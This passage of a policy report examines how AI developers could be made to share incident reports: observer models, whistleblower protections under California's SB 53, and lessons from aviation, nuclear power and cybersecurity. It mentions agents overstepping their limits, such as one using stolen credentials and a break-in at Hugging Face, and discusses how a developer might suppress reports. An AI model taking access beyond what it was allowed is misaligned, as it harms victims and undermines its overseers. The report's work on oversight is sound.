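METR's investigation after the Hugging Face break-in, the best-known outside review of 2026, fell short of this. OpenAI decided which weeks the investigators would examine, and OpenAI's handling of the incident was out of scope. Outsiders who compare companies usually have even less access. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers on safety, acknowledges it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful.

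*AI Security Priorities* ranks protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh in importance. Some of its authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits, and they disclose that the company could profit from the recommendation. This is a reason for some caution about the ranking, but audits would be useful regardless of who sold them.

A determined suppressor would keep the incident off the list of 200 events. The auditor could examine every event on the list and still not find an incident recorded only in a lawyer's private notes. She would have a better chance if she could also sample the raw alerts and the list of runs, because S would then have to hide the incident in several sets of records, some of which other companies might hold.

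### Several observers

Another company may also have seen the incident itself. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists companies, users, victims and others with knowledge of an incident as possible sources of reports. At least four groups besides S's management might know what its agents did:

- Victims can report what happened to their own systems, though they may not know whose agents did it. As Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in five days before OpenAI revealed its role.
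- Outside evaluators may see an agent overstep during a test.
- Cloud providers can see unusual network traffic from the computers they rent to S, but probably not what the agent was trying to do.
- Employees know the most, and may be the only witnesses if an incident never leaves the company.

If m observers each independently report an incident with probability p, the chance that all stay silent is (1 − p)^m. With five observers, each with a 30% chance of reporting, this is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. S's secret would therefore come out about 83% of the time, even though each observer is more likely to stay silent than to report. With nine such observers, the chance of silence falls to about 4%.

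The observers' decisions are unlikely to be independent. Suppose that confidentiality contracts prevent all five observers from speaking in half of all incidents, and that in the other half each has a 60% chance of speaking. Each observer still speaks in 30% of incidents, but the chance that nobody speaks is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4⁵, or about 51%. If the observers decided independently, it would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

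Shared interests can have the same effect. An evaluator wants S to hire it again, a cloud provider wants to keep a large customer, and employees who own shares in S lose money if its value falls. They all have the strongest reason to stay silent about the incidents that would damage S most. Five engineers on one team may also each assume that one of the others will report the incident.

The number of observers depends on the incident too. If an agent enters another company's servers, victims, cloud staff and employees may know about it. If S's March incident stayed on S's own network, only a few employees may know, and they all work for the same managers.

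### What protects an employee who speaks up

Whistleblower laws aim to raise p by making it less risky for employees to speak. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee in California can report a developer to the authorities for failing to report a critical safety incident, and the law protects the employee from retaliation. This protection covers employees who are honestly mistaken, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe that the developer failed to report. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel and update their boards every quarter on the concerns it receives, which would make it harder for a board to claim later that it knew nothing.

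The protection is much weaker for most control incidents. S's March incident probably wasn't a critical safety incident, so S broke no reporting rule by withholding it, and an employee who revealed it would not be reporting a violation. Employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents are also protected when they report dangers that involve no violation, but only if those dangers result from a catastrophic risk. LawAI worries that the high threshold for such a risk will discourage people from coming forward.

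A legal duty to file nil returns would help detect a withheld report. A false return would pass every check in the protocol, but S would be breaking the law by signing it, and any employee who knew about the incident would be protected in reporting the violation. This may be the most useful effect of nil returns, though a return owed only under a voluntary agreement would probably not have it.

SB 53 doesn't protect contractors or outside evaluators from retaliation, although developers often use both for safety tests. The state can fine a developer up to $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial for a large company. An employee who sues successfully can also win damages, and a court can order the developer to stop.

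The Future of Life Institute scored company policies out of 10 and gave Anthropic 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. None of the other five companies scored above 1. The institute gave zero points wherever it found no information, so a low score can reflect secrecy as well as a bad policy. It didn't assess Amazon or Microsoft.

Meta scored zero on whether its policy states that nondisclosure and non-disparagement agreements can't prevent people from raising safety concerns. An arbitration ruling bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Meta director, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with a $50,000 fine for each breach, though her case doesn't involve an AI incident. All nine companies scored zero on checking for retaliation against whistleblowers in the year after an investigation ends. An employee who waits to see how earlier whistleblowers fared may well decide to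 stay silent.

### From one sender to several

Reliable broadcast assigns one sender to each message. If victims, evaluators, cloud providers and employees can all report the same incident, the developers can aim for a guarantee about incidents rather than messages: if at least one correct observer (one that reports what it knows) knows of a reportable incident, every correct developer eventually delivers a report of it. To suppress the incident, S would have to keep every observer silent.

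California's SB 53 already allows for more than one sender, because it requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as from developers, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. But the office has no duty to relay either the public's reports or S's own to S's rivals.

The forwarding scheme needs little change to accept outside reports. A developer that receives a signed report from a cloud provider can check the signature and forward the report as it would forward one from S. An anonymous employee can't sign in her own name, but a regulator or another trusted organization could confirm her identity privately and sign the report for her.

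With more senders, two observers may describe one incident so differently that readers count it twice. A rival could also accuse S falsely, and the rival's signature would show only who made the accusation. Reports from outsiders should therefore be labeled as unconfirmed by S, and S should be able to attach a signed reply.

Outside reports are most useful when combined with nil returns and committed logs. Suppose a cloud provider reports in June that one of S's agents used stolen credentials on March 12. All five rivals already have S's signed return for March, which contains three zeros. If an auditor finds the incident in S's log, S knew about it and the return was false. If the log has no such entry, S can still claim that it never noticed the incident, and the auditor can check that claim by looking for an alert from March 12.

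## What has made competitors report in other industries?

Airlines, nuclear power companies and the targets of cyberattacks all have reasons to hide their failures, but each has found ways to share at least some of them. Aviation has done this successfully for the longest time, and most of its reports come from individual employees rather than from the companies.

### Aviation: pilots report to NASA

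On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia. They descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline, which NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* identifies as United, told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

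The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting program in May 1975. Pilots had a reason not to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, and the FAA handed the job of receiving reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976, with FAA funding.

A report goes through four steps:

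1. Somebody files it. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) invites reports from pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers "or any other person".
2. Two analysts read it within five working days. One of them may phone the reporter to clear up details.
3. NASA removes everything that could identify the reporter. It sends back the top strip of the form, which has the reporter's name on it, as proof of filing.
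4. NASA destroys the original and keeps only the anonymous record.

In return, the FAA won't fine a pilot or suspend her license for breaking a rule if she meets four conditions, though it may still find that she broke it. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found her in violation in the previous five years. And she must have sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she became aware of it or should have.

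The waiver works like insurance. Suppose a pilot strays from her assigned altitude and thinks there is a 20% chance that the FAA will find out and suspend her. Reporting removes that risk, and with certain exceptions the FAA can't use her report against her. The waiver is attractive only because the FAA can punish her.

ASRS began with about 400 reports a month. In February 2026 it received 8,846, including 4,695 from airline and air taxi pilots and 1,302 from flight attendants. It has received over 2.3 million since 1976. The growth probably reflects trust, though more flights or more mistakes would also produce more reports.

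Lessons reach other airlines in two ways. When a report describes a hazard, NASA can alert whoever is able to fix it, though it has no power to order changes. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles International Airport said it would enlarge and move a painted marking that pilots could miss in bad weather. NASA also publishes selected reports in a searchable database and a monthly newsletter, which any airline can read.

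NASA doesn't pass on every report. In February 2026 it issued 36 alerts, about one for every 250 reports it received, and only some reports get the full analysis needed to enter the public database. In terms of reliable broadcast, all airlines can access the same published records, but NASA's analysts decide which reports become records. This is a reasonable tradeoff for a system that receives thousands of reports a month.

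An airline's management can't stop reports to this system on its own. If a captain doesn't report a near miss, the first officer or the controller still can. NASA combines reports of the same event into one record, which also helps avoid counting an incident twice. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, cites a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft that shows the value of extra sources. The FAA's reporting systems captured an estimated 91% of the collisions. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that others had submitted.

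The same design did much worse on the railroads. Wei and Heim note that only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies took part in NASA's confidential reporting system for rail, and that some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. A neutral recipient and a promise of confidentiality were therefore not enough to get most companies to join. One likely reason is that the railroads themselves had to take part, whereas a pilot can report to NASA without her airline's approval.

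### Nuclear power: competitors inspect one another

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 had a history much like Flight 514's. In September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, but corrected the error in time. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, found that the lesson had not reached the operators in Pennsylvania, who made much the same mistake.

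Later in 1979 the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that runs a commercial US reactor belongs to it. Teams of INPO staff and engineers from other companies visit each plant about every two years, watch the operators at work and grade the plant. INPO gives the results to the company's executives but doesn't publish them. It also collects its members' reports of equipment failures and mistakes, analyzes them, and sends out warnings. On later visits, the teams check whether the plant has acted on the important warnings, a step that neither reliable broadcast nor ASRS includes.

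Companies had strong reasons to cooperate with INPO. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and takes a plant's INPO grade into account when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can shut a plant down, and it has its own mandatory reporting system, which Wei and Heim classify as a tool for accountability that can lead to regulatory action. INPO's private criticism was easier to accept when the alternative was action by a public regulator.

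The companies also had less to lose by helping one another. Most were regulated monopolies when they founded INPO, so a well-run plant in Ohio couldn't take customers from one in Georgia. INPO survived when some states opened their electricity markets to competition in the 1990s, which suggests that competition need not destroy a sharing scheme that already works. Its survival is weaker evidence that fierce competitors would create one. Even competing nuclear plants sell identical electricity, so a company gives away little by explaining how it maintains a valve.

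US nuclear operators reported mainly because they feared one another's accidents. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because a disaster at the worst plant could have ended public support for all of them. They also had a financial reason for this fear. If the damages from an accident exceed the plant's own insurance, US law requires every reactor operator in the country to contribute to the rest.

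Regular visits by INPO's experts make problems harder to hide, but a company can still mislead inspectors. The limits of inspection were clear again in 2002 at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, where workers found that leaking acid had eaten a deep cavity into the reactor's lid over several years. Neither INPO's inspectors nor the NRC's had caught it, and the plant's operator later agreed to pay $28 million over false statements to the NRC about the problem.

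### Cybersecurity: legal protection with few participants

Since the late 1990s, companies in banking, electricity and other sectors have pooled warnings through information sharing and analysis centers, each serving one industry. In 2016 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service through which companies and government agencies exchange machine-readable threat indicators, such as the internet address of a server that attackers are using.

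The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects private companies from liability when they share threat information under its procedures, according to IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), a report from the inspectors general of seven federal bodies. Before sharing, companies must remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

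The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general has tracked how many organizations use AIS. The figures below are from its 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
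| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Participation in AIS fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024. The number of items shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency stopped contributing over security concerns. The Record reported that the inspector general did not specify those concerns. The recovery in 2024 also depended on one contributor, a cybersecurity company that joined that March. It supplied more than 4 million items to each of two AIS collections, which was 89% of one and 83% of the other. Without it, the year's total would have been little more than 2 million.

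The total can therefore be large even when most participants only receive information and very few share any. It also doesn't measure the quality of that information, which an earlier DHS OIG review found CISA had made limited progress in improving.

The inspector general puts much of the blame on CISA for not doing enough to recruit and keep participants. This is plausible, but the audit had little evidence about why organizations left. The auditors asked 135 participants for their views, and 10 answered, all of them private companies. Those interviewed found AIS useful, but they were still using it and so were likely to view it favorably.

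Companies may also have moved to other channels. IC OIG found that the sharing of threat information had improved for 2023 and 2024. Agencies and companies exchanged warnings through email, websites, written reports and meetings, and the Treasury launched a separate feed for banks in May 2024. The decline of AIS therefore shows that one program failed, but it doesn't show that cybersecurity sharing failed in general.

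It does show that protection from lawsuits isn't enough. The 2015 law was in force for the whole period in the table, and two-thirds of the participants still left. Legal protection removes one reason not to report, but a company still needs a reason to spend staff time informing its competitors.

The law's protections have since become unreliable. The law was originally due to expire in September 2025, and Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports two lapses. A stopgap measure extends it until December 11, 2026. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes the deadlock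 to Senator Rand Paul, who insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech.

If the law expires, companies keep their protection for information they shared while it was in force. But a lawyer at S approving a five-year sharing agreement can't assume the law will last that long. The law also might not cover all of S's March report. The description of how the agent got credentials could count as a threat indicator, but an account of how S trained the agent probably wouldn't.

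### Should the law protect reports or demand them?

Wei and Heim studied nine safety-critical industries and classified 28 reporting systems from seven of them. Fifteen of the systems exist mainly to help others learn from failures, and the other 13 to hold somebody accountable. A report can lead to regulatory action in 12 of the 13 accountability systems, but in only two of the 15 learning systems. Few systems try to do both, because a company that expects a fine will not report freely.

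Their classification also suggests that a regulator can share what it receives. In 25 of the 28 systems, including 12 of the 13 accountability systems, the recipient releases information from the reports or shares it with other trusted organizations. The new AI laws in California and New York are cautious by comparison, because they provide for anonymized annual summaries but no duty to warn other developers.

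Some evidence supports mandatory reporting. Wei and Heim cite a finding that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, perhaps because companies took more care. By another estimate, medical device manufacturers, which are legally required to report, submit 90% of the reports in the US drug regulator's central database, so most of those reports might not exist without the requirement.

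A company required to report may still disclose as little as the wording allows. Some state laws exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. Car manufacturers facing vague federal rules denied that defects existed or that they affected safety, and one later recalled vehicles for those same defects. An AI developer could likewise interpret "significant" or "materially increased" narrowly to avoid reporting an incident.

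Mandates also tend to cover only serious harm, as the state AI laws do. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

The case for protection is that people report more when a report can't hurt them. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. Saying so is easier than actually reporting, but the volume of reports to NASA also suggests that protection increases reporting. Protection could also reduce the temptation to keep fewer logs.

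Critics answer that a safe harbor can protect companies that were careless. Suppose that S never isolated its test environment properly because that would have delayed a product. If a prompt report gave S full immunity, S would have saved money by being careless and faced no penalty. Secrecy also has a drawback for the public. In 1992, in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*, a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO reports that the industry had supplied voluntarily. The ruling helped INPO's members write frankly, but people who lived near the plants couldn't read the reports.

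The FAA's waiver answers part of this objection, because it covers honest mistakes and excludes accidents, crimes and deliberate violations. It also requires five years without a violation, which is reasonable for a pilot but probably not for a company running many thousands of agents. For AI, the condition might instead be that S hasn't had an incident from the same known flaw before. A bigger difference is that the waiver protects pilots from the FAA, whereas S mainly fears lawsuits, and protecting S from those takes something away from victims. A fair compromise would keep S's report out of court but leave plaintiffs free to obtain the original logs and question the engineers. S could then write a frank report without hurting its defense, and would still be answerable for negligence.

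Governments can combine the two approaches. Airlines must report certain accidents and collisions to the FAA, while their pilots report lesser events to NASA. Wei and Heim likewise suggest that separate goals may need separate systems. For AI, that would mean a mandatory channel for serious incidents and a protected one for near misses, with different recipients. NIST, which sets standards but doesn't regulate AI companies, could perhaps receive the near-miss reports.

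### What AI developers have in common with these industries

The table lists conditions that seem to have helped elsewhere.

| Condition | Where it helped | Do AI developers have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Employees can report without management's consent | Aviation | Partly; California's protection mostly covers critical safety incidents |
| The recipient can't punish and doesn't compete | Aviation | No established channel |
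| Reporting removes a penalty | Aviation | Rarely, since most control incidents break no reporting law |
| Many reports, so that one source is hard to identify | Aviation | No |
| Outside experts inspect every company regularly | Nuclear power | Not yet; Illinois will require annual audits from 2028 |
| One company's accident harms all the others | Nuclear power | Partly |
| An insurer or regulator makes it expensive to stay out | Nuclear power | No |
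| The law protects companies that share | Cybersecurity | Only for some security information, while the 2015 law lasts |

AI developers lack most of these conditions, and Wei and Heim identify other obstacles. The FAA runs some of its voluntary programs with labor unions, which hardly exist in AI. Developers also compete hard and have been reluctant to share details of their models and training data. If AI companies worked as closely with their regulator as airlines do with the FAA, they might capture it.

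Anonymity would be especially hard to protect. A pilot's report to ASRS is one of more than 8,000 that month. If only three AI reports arrived in a month and one described an agent that took credentials during a test, S's managers would know which team to question. An AI version of ASRS would have to delay publication or combine similar cases, and either would make the warning less useful to engineers at A to E.

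AI developers only partly share the fear that held the nuclear companies together. After the Hugging Face break-in, the state attorneys general sent their demands to OpenAI, while the White House's order to disclose incidents applied to every developer. A rival could see the demands on OpenAI as an opportunity, or the White House order as a threat.

Governments could strengthen the shared interest by copying the nuclear liability rule. Suppose the six developers had to split equally any damages above a certain level, whichever of them caused the accident. If an accident at C caused $3 billion in damages above that level, S would owe $500 million. A warning from S that lowered the chance of such an accident by one percentage point would save S an expected $5 million, which might outweigh the embarrassment of sending it. But C would pay only a sixth of those damages, so it would have less reason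 to be careful. The nuclear companies faced the same problem, and part of their answer was to let competitors inspect them.
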